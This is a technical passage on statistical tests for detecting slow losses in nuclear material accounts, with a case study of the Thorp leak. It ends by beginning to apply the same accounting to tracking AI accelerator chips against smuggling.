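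| Closings a year | Chance of a false alarm with the threshold left at 1.645 | Threshold for separate values | Page's threshold h, with k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.645 | 1.1 |
| 12 | 46% | 2.63 | 3.4 |
| 52 | 93% | 3.09 | 5.0 |
| 250 | over 99% | 3.53 | 6.6 |

The simulated series must therefore be as long as the period for which the inspector states the false alarm probability. Sandia's example data cover 6,480 hours (270 days), which the tutorial treats as one operating year. The tutorial warns users to be careful with data of a different length.

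Running several tests on the same balances also raises the overall false alarm rate. Three independent tests, each with a 5% false alarm probability per year, would together raise at least one false alarm in 14% of years. Tests on the same data overlap, so their combined rate is lower, but it can't be less than 5%. In his published examples of PROSA, Beedgen set each of the program's three tests at 5%, so an inspector who acted on an alarm from any of them would have had a higher overall rate.

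The remedy is to run all the tests on each simulated year and choose thresholds that let 5% of years trigger at least one. Many sets of thresholds meet this condition, but some are much worse at detecting losses than others. Bonner, Burr and colleagues (2017), in *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards*, simulated a loss of 0.3σ in each of twelve periods at a model plant. Page's test on SITMUF detected the loss 71% of the time, and two Page's tests with different settings detected it 74% of the time. A combination of Page's test, the running total and GEMUF detected it only 23% of the time.

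Sharing the 5% among three tests does not by itself explain so large a drop. The Neyman-Pearson test detected this loss 82% of the time, and with only a third of the allowance it would still detect it about 67% of the time. A combination detects every loss that any of its tests detects, so the thresholds in this one must have left Page's test with very little of the allowance. Bonner and colleagues present their thresholds as examples and do not claim they are optimal.

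If an inspectorate monitors 20 balance areas across its sites, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm per year, it should expect an average of one false alarm a year and has a 64% chance of at least one.

### How many simulated years are enough

A threshold found by simulation is an estimate. Sandia's tutorial suggests simulating 50 years, or 20 on a slow computer, and uses 300 for its plots. At a target false alarm probability of 5%, only two or three of 50 simulated years lie above the threshold, so one unusual year can change the threshold considerably. The table gives the range in which the true false alarm probability would lie 95% of the time.

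| Simulated years | Years above the chosen threshold | True false alarm probability |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1–25% |
| 50 | 2 | 1–14% |
| 300 | 15 | 3–8% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 3.8–6.5% |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 4.9–5.1% |

For Page's test with monthly closings, estimating the threshold h from 50 simulated years could give anything from about 2.5 to 4.5. The tutorial's 50 runs are therefore enough to learn the software but not to set a threshold for a real plant. According to the tutorial, the uncertainty shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs. Bonner and colleagues used 100,000 runs, which made their detection probabilities repeatable to within one percentage point.

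The tutorial also tells users to expect a threshold near 0.5 for Page's test on SITMUF, which is hard to reconcile with the theory. Its balance period of 416 hours gives 15 full periods, for which the threshold h should be about 3.7 when k is 0.5. If SITMUF had its intended standard deviation of one, a single value above 1 would exceed the tutorial's threshold, and this would happen in 16% of periods at a plant with no losses. The scores in the exercise must therefore vary much less than the theory predicts, but the tutorial does not explain why. An inspector should repeat the simulation before using a threshold from another program or data set.

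### When the error model is wrong

If a simulation uses the wrong error distribution, running it more times will not correct the result. In a 1987 example by Beedgen with no losses, assuming input errors of 0.3% when they were really 1% sent both Page's test and the running total far out of bounds within 23 balances.

An underestimated systematic error can be hard to notice in monthly tests and still cause many false alarms in a test that accumulates evidence over several months. Suppose the inspector at the invented plant knows all the random errors and the stocktaking errors, but assumes a systematic error of 0.3% for receipts and shipments when it is really 1%. A test of one month's difference then has a false alarm probability of about 6% instead of 5%. The probability rises to about 23% for a test of the total over twelve months without recalibration.

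Overstating the errors makes losses harder to detect. If the same inspector assumes a systematic error of 2%, the threshold for the yearly total rises so far that a theft of 1 kg a month has only about a 5% chance of detection after a year, compared with 46% under the correct model. The inspector gets no warning of this mistake because it doesn't cause extra alarms.

Beedgen suggested that plant operators who know nothing is missing could use such alarms to find which part of their measurement model is wrong.

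### How well anyone knows the errors

Inspectors estimate measurement errors partly by measuring again some of the items that the operator has already measured. The two results for an item differ because of both parties' errors, and the inspector has to separate them. A method due to the statistician Frank Grubbs uses the fact that the true amounts vary from item to item and affect both sets of results, while the random errors are unrelated:

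inspector's random error variance = variance of inspector's results − covariance of the two sets

The calculation applies within one inspection, during which the systematic errors stay the same. The differences between inspections then give an estimate of those errors.

These estimates are rough. In simulations by Bonner and colleagues of five inspections with ten items measured at each, the estimated standard deviation of the random error had a relative uncertainty of 8% to 37%, depending on the shape of the error distribution. For the systematic error it was about 50%, because five inspections provide only five values of the bias.

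Bonner and colleagues then examined how such uncertainty affects detection. They gave the estimates of random error a relative uncertainty of 30% and those of systematic error 50%, and simulated a loss of one σ in each of periods 6 to 9 of 12. The table shows some of their results.

| Test | Detection probability, errors known | 95% range, errors uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Separate inventory differences | 15% | 9–41% |
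| Separate SITMUF values | 82% | 59–99% |
| Page's test on SITMUF | 100% | 96–100% |
| CUMUF | 50% | 11–92% |
| GEMUF | 57% | 26–97% |

Bonner and colleagues identify CUMUF as the test most sensitive to changes in σ and Page's test on SITMUF as one of the least sensitive. The choice of loss exaggerates this difference. Page's test was almost certain to detect the loss, so its detection probability had little room to change, while CUMUF's started at 50%, where a small change in σ has the greatest effect. A smaller loss would probably have produced a wider range of detection probabilities for Page's test.

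Uncertainty about the size of measurement errors also makes false alarms harder to control. Burr, Bonner and colleagues, in *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, studied thresholds for the differences between operators' and inspectors' measurements. In one example, the inspector estimates the standard deviation of these differences from three past inspections of ten items each, and random and systematic errors are equal in size. If the inspector sets the threshold at 1.65 times the estimate, aiming for a 5% false alarm probability, the true probability is 5% or less only 38% of the time. To be 99% sure of meeting the 5% limit, the inspector needs a multiplier of 2.94, or 4.23 if the systematic error is four times the random error.

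The same difficulty arises in the simplest case, where the past values are independent and the inspector estimates both their average and their standard deviation. The multiplier for 99% confidence is then 3.74 with ten past values, 2.81 with 20 and 2.52 with 30. An inspector who knew σ exactly would have a 95% chance of detecting a loss of 3.29σ. That chance falls to about a third with the multiplier for ten past values and about three-quarters with the multiplier for 30.

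### Training the model on plant data

A plant's own balances can improve the error model. Burr and Hamada proposed a Bayesian method that starts with a covariance matrix, Σ, calculated from the instruments and adjusts it as loss-free balances accumulate. Their proposal grew out of plans to use process monitoring data, the readings operators use to run the plant from hour to hour. Those data need a training period to establish what is normal, and Burr and Hamada suggested using the same period to update Σ. They ran simulations to assess how much the estimate of Σ improved with more training data.

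As a simplified example, suppose the inspector knows Σ except for its overall scale, and the initial estimate of σ has a relative uncertainty of 30%, which makes it about as precise as an estimate from five or six independent balances. Twelve loss-free monthly balances would reduce the uncertainty to about 17%, and four years of them would reduce it to about 10%.

The gain is much smaller for systematic errors, which matter most for slow losses. If technicians do not recalibrate an instrument during the year, twelve balances contain twelve values of its random error but only one of its bias. The inspector would need data from many calibration periods to learn how large the biases usually are.

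Training can also hide a theft that is already under way. Suppose someone takes 1 kg a month from the invented plant throughout the training period. If the inspector treats the average difference as normal and subtracts it from later balances, the theft will not show up in the accounts as long as it continues at the same rate.

The problem remains if the inspector keeps the expected difference at zero and uses the training data only to estimate Σ. The steady loss adds 1 kg² to the estimated covariance of every pair of months, so the inspector would estimate the variance of the monthly transfer bias as about 1.37 kg² instead of 0.37 kg². In the long run, a test of the running total would detect the theft only about 6% of the time, compared with 50% under the correct model.

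Estimating measurement errors from repeated measurements of the same material, as Grubbs's method does, is safer than estimating them from past material balances. If a thief removed some of the material before both measurements, both results would be lower, but the difference between them would still reflect only measurement error. This works only if the operator reports honest data, as the method assumes. If past balances are the only source of data, the inspector can use only those from periods that ended with a cleanout and an independently checked inventory.

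The inspector should also compare the trained model with the errors expected from the instruments' physics and calibration. Metrologists call unexplained variation beyond those expected errors "dark uncertainty". In repeated measurements of one item, it points to an unknown source of error, but in a series of balances, a loss could also cause it.

### Working through an alarm

Even with a sound model and a good threshold, an alarm shows only that the expected errors would rarely produce such balances. The investigator still has to find the cause. Later balances help because different causes affect them differently.

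| Cause | Effect on later balances | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer recorded in the wrong month | The next difference is off by the same amount in the opposite direction | Compare the accounts with shipping papers |
| Error in one stocktaking | The next difference is off by the same amount in the opposite direction | Measure the stock again |
| Biased instrument | The shift lasts until recalibration | Measure a standard of known mass |
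| Material stuck in equipment | The shift continues, then reverses at a cleanout | Measure or empty the equipment |
| Removal or leak | The missing material does not reappear in the accounts | Rule out the other causes and search for the material |

It makes sense to check the records first, since that is quick and cheap. Staff can look for copying errors, missing or duplicated transfers and calculation errors, and can reanalyse retained samples. Technicians then check the instruments against standards. If they find a bias, they should correct all the balances since the last good calibration and rerun the test on the corrected series. Resetting the score to zero without an explanation would discard the evidence that raised the alarm.

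The next places to look are pipes, filters, glove boxes and waste, where material can collect without entering the accounts. The powder at Tokaimura built up this way for years. If the search doesn't find enough material to explain the gap, staff can stop the process, gather the material in forms that are easier to measure, and take a new inventory, ideally with different instruments because the same ones would repeat any bias. If none of these checks explains the gap, removal becomes the leading explanation.

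This order helps investigators avoid a needless shutdown, but it also gives a thief time. A full cleanout could easily take longer than the one to three weeks a prepared state could need to turn plutonium oxide into weapon components. Managers can reduce the risk by stopping shipments and preserving camera recordings as soon as the alarm sounds, running several checks at once, and setting a deadline for each.

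Burr and colleagues point out that domestic safeguards in the United States do not allow for the facility itself altering its accounts, while international inspectors have to. An international inspector therefore cannot settle an alarm by accepting the operator's corrected figures. Instead, the inspector measures a random sample of items, multiplies the average difference from the operator's values by the number of items in the group, and adjusts the balance by the result.

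### The leak at Thorp

At Thorp, a British nuclear fuel reprocessing plant, staff received several warnings of a real slow loss and explained them away. The plant chopped up spent fuel, dissolved it in nitric acid and passed the solution through a centrifuge to a suspended tank, where operators weighed it and measured its uranium and plutonium. The tank swayed during use until the pipe feeding it failed from metal fatigue, and solution leaked onto the floor of a sealed, steel-lined cell.

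The leak had begun by August 2004, and a camera inspection found it on 20 April 2005. Livens and Bodel, in *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*, use the investigation by the Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, to report that 83,000 litres had escaped, containing 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium (20 significant quantities). Other accounts differ somewhat. Lyman gives about 190 kg of plutonium, and the operator's Board of Inquiry put the lost material at 19 tonnes. None of the material left the cell, and the operator later recovered it.

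The pipe broke upstream of the measuring tank, the plant's main measurement point, so the missing solution never reached it. The loss therefore appeared in the shipper-receiver difference, the gap between the amount of material declared for the incoming fuel and the amount the plant measured after dissolving it.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005) summarizes the Board of Inquiry's findings on what staff knew and when:

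- **July to August 2004:** The shipper-receiver difference was slightly outside its normal tolerance. Safeguards staff were not concerned by so small a deviation.
- **November 2004 and February 2005:** Samples from the cell's sumps, the low points where leaked liquid collects, contained uranium. Investigators found no evidence that anyone acted on the results at the time.
- **About 15 January 2005:** The pipe probably broke more severely, since the liquid level and the temperature in the cell rose quickly.
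- **March 2005:** The accounts showed a large discrepancy. Staff took it for an error in a complex calculation.
- **April 2005:** A new calculation confirmed the loss, which had occurred over three processing campaigns. Managers then ordered the camera inspection.

The accounting system caused part of the delay. Livens and Bodel explain that it could take more than a month after a campaign ended to produce the figures, and that the system existed to meet non-proliferation commitments, not to monitor the plant. But the main cause was that staff didn't believe a leak was possible. They regarded Thorp as a new plant with fully welded pipes, and assumed that a loss of this size had to be a paperwork error. Rechecking the figures was a reasonable response to the March discrepancy, but staff concluded that the cause was an arithmetical error before the check had found one.

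They also expected the sump alarm to warn them of any serious leak. The level gauge had produced more than 100 spurious alarms between July 2004 and March 2005, and operators had investigated only two. According to Livens and Bodel, the gauge had been in a low-level alarm state for 85% of its operating time since 2000. When the camera revealed the leak, the gauge still showed a normal level because it was faulty. The operators had learned to ignore the gauge after so many false alarms, and preventing this is the practical reason for controlling the false alarm probability of any test.

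A sequential test might have helped a little. Page's test would have added the small excess from summer 2004 to the next campaign's result. But three campaigns provide only three values, each at least a month late, and by March the discrepancy was large enough to see without a statistical test. Faster accounting and a rule requiring staff to inspect the cell after an unexplained discrepancy would have helped more.

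The U.S. Department of Energy expected the cleanup to cost more than $500 million. A court fined the operator £500,000, and the plant did not receive permission to restart until January 2007. An earlier leak at Thorp, discovered in 1998, had also gone unnoticed for years despite signs in the sumps. An internal inquiry into that leak made 28 recommendations, but the company kept no formal record of how far it had carried them out. Livens and Bodel conclude that carrying them out properly would probably have prevented the later, more serious leak.

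### Use in plants

BNFL is the best-documented industrial user of SITMUF and Page's test, thanks to Jones's papers, but the Thorp plant closed in 2018. Most published applications elsewhere are trials or later analyses. Beedgen reported that PROSA had processed real data from existing facilities, and he and Seifert published results for the Barnwell trial and the Karlsruhe plant.

Burr and colleagues describe a simpler, routine criterion, in which an accountancy system raises an alarm when a single balance exceeds two to three times its σ. Euratom's rule is similar.

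Sequential tests remain available in software that the U.S. Department of Energy paid for and that anyone may use. Shoman's 2024 guide to the software covers SITMUF and Page's test. He writes that many organizations use its statistical routines, but he does not name the organizations or say which tests they use. The IAEA has also kept an interest in sequential tests. Four of the five researchers behind the 2017 comparison worked there, and they recommend the SITMUF transformation. However, their paper is a simulation study and does not describe the agency's inspection practice.

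## Comparing the tests on abrupt and slow losses

Statisticians compare the tests by calculation and simulation because real thefts of nuclear material are too rare, and too seldom published, to provide enough data. The ranking depends on the loss pattern and on how long instrument biases last.

### Twelve independent balances

Suppose a plant closes its books twelve times a year and the errors of the twelve differences are independent, each with a standard deviation of σ. Every test has a false alarm probability of 5% for the year. The table gives the chance of detecting each of three losses by the end of the year. The figures for Page's test, with k = 0.5 and h = 3.4, come from calculating the probability distribution of its score period by period.

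| Test | 0.5σ in every period (6σ in all) | 6σ in one period | 3σ in one period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each period separately | 18% | over 99% | 66% |
| Total, tested once at the end | 53% | 53% | 22% |
| Page's test | 39% | 99% | 35–45% |
| GEMUF, tested once at the end | 15% | 99% | 45% |
| Neyman-Pearson test for that pattern | 53% | over 99% | 91% |

The total does best on the slow loss. With independent errors and equal removals, it is the Neyman-Pearson test, so no test with the same false alarm rate can detect the loss more than 53% of the time. Page's test does worse because its allowance of 0.5 cancels the average loss, so only measurement errors can raise the score to the threshold. It does give some early warning, having raised an alarm about 15% of the time by the sixth period, when the thief has taken half the material. The total gives no result until December.

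A loss of 6σ in one period is so large that every test except the one on the year's total is almost certain to detect it. The total has a standard deviation of 3.5σ, so the loss is only 1.7 times that.

The tests differ more on the 3σ loss. Checking each period separately works best here because that test raises an alarm on a single high value. Page's test does better in the middle of the year than at either end. By mid-year its score is above zero more than 40% of the time, so the loss often adds to an already positive score. If the score still falls just short of the alarm threshold, values from later periods can push it over, which can't happen when the loss is in the last period.

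Based on these figures, an inspector worried about slow losses would add up the year's differences. That advice depends on the errors being independent, and it can be badly wrong at a plant with persistent biases.

### Sixty balances with a persistent bias

Avenhaus and colleagues compared six tests on a model reprocessing plant that handles 10 tonnes of plutonium in a working year of 200 days. The plant closes its books every five working days for 60 periods, or a year and a half, and technicians never recalibrate the instruments. The difference for a single period has a σ of 4 kg, but the total over all 60 periods has a σ of 154 kg, nearly all of it from bias.

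The plant loses 30 kg in one of nine ways. The table gives the chance of detecting the loss by the 60th closing, with a 5% false alarm probability for the whole series. "Transformed" means the uncorrelated differences, and the tests on them check for both apparent losses and apparent gains.

| Periods with a loss | Neyman-Pearson | Running total, every closing | Page's test, original differences | Separate transformed differences | Page's test, transformed | Power One test, transformed |
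|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | 97% | 8% | 8% | 13% | 76% | 32% |
| 11–50 | 92% | 5% | 8% | 10% | 55% | 46% |
| 21–60 | 97% | 5% | 8% | 12% | 89% | 71% |
| 10–15 and 35–40 | over 99% | 6% | 8% | 59% | 91% | 52% |
| 20–25 and 45–50 | over 99% | 6% | 8% | 75% | 96% | 72% |
| 30–35 and 55–60 | over 99% | 5% | 8% | 81% | 98% | 70% |
| Every fifth, 1 to 36 | over 99% | 6% | 8% | 19% | 83% | 42% |
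| Every fifth, 11 to 46 | over 99% | 5% | 8% | 20% | 49% | 38% |
| Every fifth, 21 to 56 | over 99% | 5% | 8% | 25% | 88% | 70% |

Page's test on the transformed differences has the highest detection probability of the practical tests in every row, and the running total's detection probability is barely above its false alarm probability. Raising the loss to 40 or 50 kg increased the detection probabilities but did not change the general pattern.

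The reason, as in Picard's uranium conversion example, is that the bias can be estimated from periods without a loss. When the series begins, the bias in a period's transfers is unknown, with a standard deviation of about 2.6 kg. A thief who spreads 30 kg over 40 periods takes only 0.75 kg in each, which is small compared with that uncertainty. But after ten periods without a loss, the average of the ten differences estimates the bias to within about 0.4 kg, and after 20 periods to within about 0.2 kg. A later loss of 0.75 kg then stands out in the transformed differences, while the running total still includes the whole bias.

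Page's test on the original differences has the same weakness. Avenhaus and colleagues set its allowance to zero, and it detected the loss 7.5% of the time for all nine patterns. A single test of the 60-period total would detect a 30 kg loss 7.3% of the time. The two rates are close because, with no allowance and a bias that dominates the differences, the test's score is usually near either zero or the full total.

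In the first row, the theft began in the first period, so there were no earlier theft-free periods from which to estimate the bias, and Page's test seldom raised an alarm during the theft. It raised one afterwards, when the differences fell and the transformed values turned negative. With a loss of 50 kg, the alarm came on average between periods 49 and 50, more than nine periods after the last removal.

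Concentrated losses produced much faster alarms. For 50 kg taken in two blocks, the first starting in period 10, Page's test raised its alarm in period 14 on average. When the first block started in period 30, the average was period 33, and the separate tests were about one period faster. The report's table gives delays of two to five periods after the first loss, although its text says 10 to 14.

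The choice of test matters far less over a short series, because the bias has not yet had time to accumulate. Avenhaus and colleagues also analyzed just the first two balances, with a loss of 19.9 kg, which the best test would detect 95% of the time if the loss followed the least detectable pattern. Checking the running total at both closings detected it 94% of the time if the thief split it evenly between the two periods and 93% if he took it all in the second. Separate tests of the transformed differences detected it 88% of the time in the first case and over 99% in the second.

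Recalibration would change the comparison over 60 periods too. Avenhaus and colleagues calculated that recalibrating the instruments after every period would reduce the σ of the total from 154 kg to 20.8 kg, ignoring systematic errors in the stocktakings. A single test of the total would then detect a 30 kg loss 42% of the time, whatever its pattern. The running total therefore performs poorly in the table largely because nobody recalibrated the instruments for a year and a half.

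### When the loss never stops

If the theft lasts for the whole series, the inspector never sees a period without theft, and the ranking of the tests reverses. Avenhaus and colleagues tried a total loss of 500 kg in the pattern that is hardest to detect, which at this plant is close to equal removals in all 60 periods. The running total detected it 90% of the time and Page's test on the original differences 94%, almost the same as the best possible test. Detection was lower on the transformed differences because the transformation had treated most of the theft as bias. There, the Power One test detected the loss 50% of the time, Page's test 26% and the separate tests 22%.

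Taking 500 kg over 60 periods means removing more than a significant quantity of plutonium every five working days. At 50 kg, which is still enough for six significant quantities, no test detected the loss more than about 9% of the time. The running total therefore does better on this pattern only when the loss is so large that other safeguards ought to reveal it. If a moderate theft begins with the first balance and never stops, no choice of test helps, and the remedy is recalibration.

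The 1985 study could not include GEMUF, which was not yet available. Seifert later simulated GEMUF on a similar plant over the same 300 working days, though with 15-day balances and a smaller total error. For 40 kg lost steadily over about two-thirds of the series, detection rates were 55–76% for unsmoothed GEMUF and 68–91% for the smoothed version, compared with 81–99% for Page's test in the 1985 study. For isolated removals, the rates were 93–98% for unsmoothed GEMUF and 78–99% for Page's test. The comparison is loose, particularly for isolated removals, which were 10 kg each in Seifert's simulations and 5 kg each in the 1985 study. The results still agree with the twelve-period example, in which GEMUF was weak on the steady loss but competitive on the single one.

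### Losses at the end of a series

Checking the running total at every closing gives early alarms only for early losses. In the twelve-period example, the total has a standard deviation of σ at the first closing and 3.5σ at the last. A loss of 3σ is therefore three times the standard deviation in January but less than nine-tenths of it in December. A December loss also has to exceed the higher threshold that repeated checking requires.

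Beedgen used this weakness to argue for GEMUF. He simulated a series from his 500-tonne model plant, with 30 kg of plutonium lost in the last of 23 periods, and ran both tests on it. The running total has only about an 11% chance of raising an alarm for such a loss. In this series it stayed below its thresholds throughout, while GEMUF raised a clear alarm in period 23.

GEMUF succeeded because the final difference was far out of line with the 22 before it, even though the sum of all 23 was unremarkable.

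One simulated series cannot give a detection probability, and the example is better evidence about the running total than about GEMUF. A loss of 30 kg in one period is very large compared with the error of a single balance. At Seifert's plant, where that error has a σ of 5.5 kg, the loss would be more than 5σ, and separate tests of 23 differences would detect it over 99% of the time. Page's test would probably have found it too. An inspector who already runs any test that concentrates on recent balances gains little from adding GEMUF to catch such a loss.

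### Losses that cross from one year into the next

The comparisons so far assume that the whole theft falls within the tested series. In *Development of Pattern Recognition Options for Combining Safeguards Subsystems*, Burr, Hamada and Skurikhin (2012) considered a thief who takes material for twelve consecutive periods but may start at any time of year. The total loss is 3.3 times the σ of the yearly total. A year-end test would detect a loss of this size 95% of the time if the theft matched the accounting year.

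The yearly test's detection probability fell to 75% when the start of the loss was unknown. Page's test detected 79% of losses in a simulation that ran for up to five years with a false alarm probability of 5% a year, although its result varied with the covariance matrix. A scan test raises an alarm when the sum of the values inside any position of a moving window is too high. This test detected 94% of losses when applied to the SITMUF values.

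The scan test's advantage probably depends on knowing how long the theft lasts. A window of twelve periods fits a twelve-period loss, wherever it starts. If the thief took the same amount in three periods, most of the window would contain only measurement error, and if he took it over three years, no window would contain more than a third of it. Page's test does not need a fixed duration, though the choice of k still makes it more sensitive to some rates of loss than others. Burr and colleagues describe it as often the second-best sequential test for a wide variety of loss patterns, which is a good reason to choose it when the pattern is unknown.

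They also recommend the pair of Page's tests that Jones devised. The earlier of their two slides on the settings correctly gives the larger k to the test for abrupt losses, but the later one swaps the two values.

### Better measurements and a better error model

Improving the instruments can matter more than changing the test. In the fuel fabrication tutorial from Sandia National Laboratories, users set every random and systematic error to 0.5%, find the threshold by simulation, and load a data set with an abrupt loss. Page's test should detect the loss in about 50–60% of the simulated years. With the suggested 50 runs, the result could vary by chance by 14 percentage points in either direction.

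An earlier exercise in Shoman's guide sets the errors at 3%. Raising them from 0.5% to 3% makes σ six times as large, so the same loss is one-sixth as large in units of σ. For a single balance tested at the 5% level, a loss with a 55% chance of detection at the smaller error would have about a 9% chance at the larger one. No statistical test can make up for the larger errors, but replacing every instrument may not be necessary. The guide invites users to reduce the error to 0.5% only at the measurement points that contribute most and see whether they get a similar result.

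The inspector also has to know how large the errors are. Burr and Hamada note that the published evaluations of sequential tests, including Jones's work and a 1986 paper by Speed and Culpin in the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society*, did not account for errors in the estimated covariance matrix, Σ. To measure the effect of these errors, they simulated a loss of 0.8σ in each of five consecutive periods. With the correct matrix, Page's test on SITMUF detected the loss 32% of the time. When each of the four standard deviations used to calculate the matrix had a relative uncertainty of 10%, the detection probability at a particular plant could be anywhere from 9% to 88%, and the false alarm probability could be anywhere from 2% to 28% instead of the intended 5%.

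A high detection probability at such a plant may therefore mean only that the test's threshold is too low and the test often raises false alarms. Comparing two tests at a nominal false alarm rate of 5% is fair only if that is the actual rate for both.

Burr and Hamada then reduced the uncertainty from 10% to 8%, and the range of detection probabilities shrank from 9–88% to 29–34%. The direction of this change is plausible, but its size is hard to believe given such a small reduction in uncertainty. They do not explain the size, which needs an independent check.

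### Learning methods and other kinds of data

Since the 1990s, researchers have proposed replacing the standard statistical model with smoothing methods or neural networks that learn what normal balances look like. Burr and Hamada (2014) tested a version of this by running joint Page's tests on SITMUF and on the residuals from other models of the series. The standard model gave higher detection probabilities than the more flexible methods when its assumptions were true or nearly true.

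This is expected from the Neyman-Pearson result. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a known Σ, a learning method can at best recover the same information from the data. It could help where the model is wrong, but a theft during training could distort it, as it can distort a trained covariance matrix.

New kinds of data offer more room for improvement. *Online Diversion Detection in Nuclear Fuel Cycles via Multimodal Observations* (Yılmaz, Hou and Hero, 2016) simulates a uranium enrichment plant that secretly makes weapon-grade material alongside its ordinary orders. The inspector sees only the time between shipments and the plant's average power use, not inventory differences. The plant makes an extra kilogram of 90% enriched uranium during about one shipment in five, raising its power by 1% each time to avoid a conspicuous delay.

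The study compared four methods after a training period of 1,000 clean shipments. One used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to check whether the distribution of recent values had changed. Two ran separate Page's tests on time and power, one with a simpler model of the customers' orders and the other with a more detailed model. The fourth ran a single Page's test on time and power together, and it was the only method to detect the diversion with a reasonable delay.

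The improvement came mostly from multiplying time by power, which gives the energy used for a shipment. The secret production raises that energy by more than six times its normal scatter for a given type of order. Neither time nor power alone shows such a clear change, because both also depend on what the customer ordered. The simulated plant had only six types of order, each with little variation, so a real plant would probably be harder to monitor.

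Adding more data to one test can also weaken it. Burr and colleagues simulated a reprocessing area with seven tanks and combined 19 data series, including tank readings and material balances. They apparently used the Mahalanobis distance, a sum of squares that Burr and Hamada compare to GEMUF. The false alarm probability was 5% per 30 days.

| Data in the test | Large loss from one tank | Very large loss spread over all tanks |
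|---|---|---|
| Readings from that tank between transfers | 99% | 5% |
| Three material balances | 50% | 95% |
| All 19 series | 85% | 32% |

A large loss here is about 3% of a month's throughput. The combined test had some chance of detecting each loss, but it did worse than a test using only the data best suited to that loss, because the other series added mainly noise. The simulation included only measurement errors, so the ordinary variations of a working plant would probably lower all these figures.

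### Choosing a test or a pair

Page's test on SITMUF is the best single choice for most plants. It was the best practical test for all nine loss patterns in the Karlsruhe comparison that had a beginning or an end, and it performs only moderately worse than the test on the total when the errors are independent. Burr and Hamada say that safeguards specialists also use it more than any other sequential test. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Historical context*, a series of papers from the late 1980s onwards showed how well it performs.

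Avenhaus and colleagues recommended adding a test of the cumulative sum of the original differences to detect losses that continue throughout the series. To control false alarms, they suggested using Bonferroni's inequality, by which the chance of at least one false alarm cannot exceed the sum of the tests' separate chances. If each of the two tests has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, the overall chance is at most 5%.

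A combination of the year-end total and separate monthly tests detects each loss only modestly less often than the better of the two alone. In the twelve-period example, suppose the inspector allots half of the 5% false-alarm probability to the total and half to the monthly tests. The pair detects the slow loss at least 41% of the time, compared with 53% for the total alone. It detects the 3σ abrupt loss at least 56% of the time, compared with 66% for the monthly tests alone, and the 6σ abrupt loss over 99% of the time. Neither test alone performs acceptably on all three losses. A third test would use a further share of the 5%, and GEMUF in particular would add little unless the inspector expects isolated losses that Page's test would miss.

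The split of the allowance between the two tests should depend on how often technicians recalibrate. At a plant that recalibrates every month, the total is a strong test for slow losses and should get at least half. If biases last for a year or more, most of the allowance should go to Page's test on SITMUF, since the total would detect only very large losses.

| Test | Strongest against | Weakest against | Speed | Dependence on Σ |
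|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SITMUF values | A large loss in one period | A small loss in every period | Usually the period of the loss | Needs the full matrix to transform the differences |
| Total, tested once | A steady loss over the whole series, if recalibration is frequent | An abrupt loss, compared with what other tests achieve | End of the series only | Needs only the σ of the total, but persistent bias dominates it |
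| Total, tested at every closing | A loss early in the series | A loss in the last period | Early alarms for early losses | Needs the σ of each total and the correlations between them |
| Page's test on SITMUF | A loss over several periods that follows a clean stretch | A steady loss from the first period, if biases persist | A few periods for concentrated losses; sometimes after a long theft has ended | Needs the full matrix; errors in it can change the false alarm rate several-fold |
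| Power One test on SITMUF | A long loss, particularly a very large one | A short or isolated loss | Slower as the clean stretch before the loss grows | Needs the full matrix |
| GEMUF | Large isolated losses | A small steady loss | Immediate for a large loss; slow for a spread-out one | Very sensitive, because it squares errors of every kind |

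## Building a difference series for AI chips

All the tests described so far start from a series of differences whose errors the inspector can estimate. AI accelerators, the data-centre chips that companies use to train and run AI models, are another stock that someone might drain a little at a time. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced ones to China since October 2022, and smugglers have responded by buying them in other countries and shipping them to China. To test for slow losses, an inspector would first need accounts of where the chips are.

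### The chip balance

The balance for a data centre has the same form as the one for a nuclear plant:

chip difference = opening count + deliveries − transfers to other sites − returns to suppliers − scrapped units − closing count

Suppose a data centre starts the month with 20,000 accelerators and receives 1,200. It sends 300 to another site, returns 90 to the supplier and scraps 10, so the book inventory is 20,800. Staff then count 20,788, a difference of 12.

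Resellers and countries need the same equation with different terms.

| Account | Added to the opening count | Subtracted | Closing count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | Deliveries | Transfers, returns, scrapped units | Chips in racks and in the spares store |
| Reseller | Purchases, returns from customers | Sales, returns to the maker, scrapped units | Chips in the warehouse |
| Country | Domestic production, imports | Exports, scrapped units | Chips held by everyone in the country |

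Transfers between two holders in the same country cancel in the national account, as transfers between two areas of a plant do.

A reseller's account can balance even when its chips go to smugglers. If it sells 500 accelerators to a front company, it records a sale of 500 and its difference is zero. The loss appears only in the buyer's account, and only if someone counts the chips the buyer still has. An inspector therefore has to match each shipment with a receipt and follow the chips to whoever finally installs them.

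The accounts also have to use the same unit. Customs papers and court records often refer to servers, which commonly hold eight accelerators each. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) mentions an inspection involving 2,107 servers, or nearly 17,000 chips at eight per server. Each chip model needs its own balance too, or a thief could replace new chips with old ones without changing the total.

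### When someone checks every serial number

Accelerators can be counted individually, without weighing or sampling. If staff find every chip and read its serial number, the count has no measurement error, and σ is zero. The 12 missing chips in the example are then 12 specific serial numbers. Staff might trace seven to an unrecorded warranty return and three to the wrong hall, leaving two unexplained chips as the finding to investigate. A trend test would add nothing, because there is no measurement noise to obscure a loss.

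This holds only if the count is free of deception as well as complete. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a committee of the US House of Representatives quotes a December 2024 investigation by the news site The Information, which found that smugglers who learned of a coming inspection had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other servers. An inspector who read those labels would have recorded a difference of zero, and no test could have detected the loss from a series of such zeros, however long.

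The safeguard is to check the chip instead of the label. Some recent accelerators can prove their identity cryptographically, by using a secret key stored in the hardware to answer a challenge. It is much harder for a smuggler to move that key to a broken server than to move a sticker.

### Samples and location checks

Checking every chip is expensive, so an inspector may check a random sample. If a fraction p of N chips is missing and the inspector looks for n of them, the estimated number missing has a standard deviation of about:

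N √[(p(1 − p)/n)(1 − n/N)]

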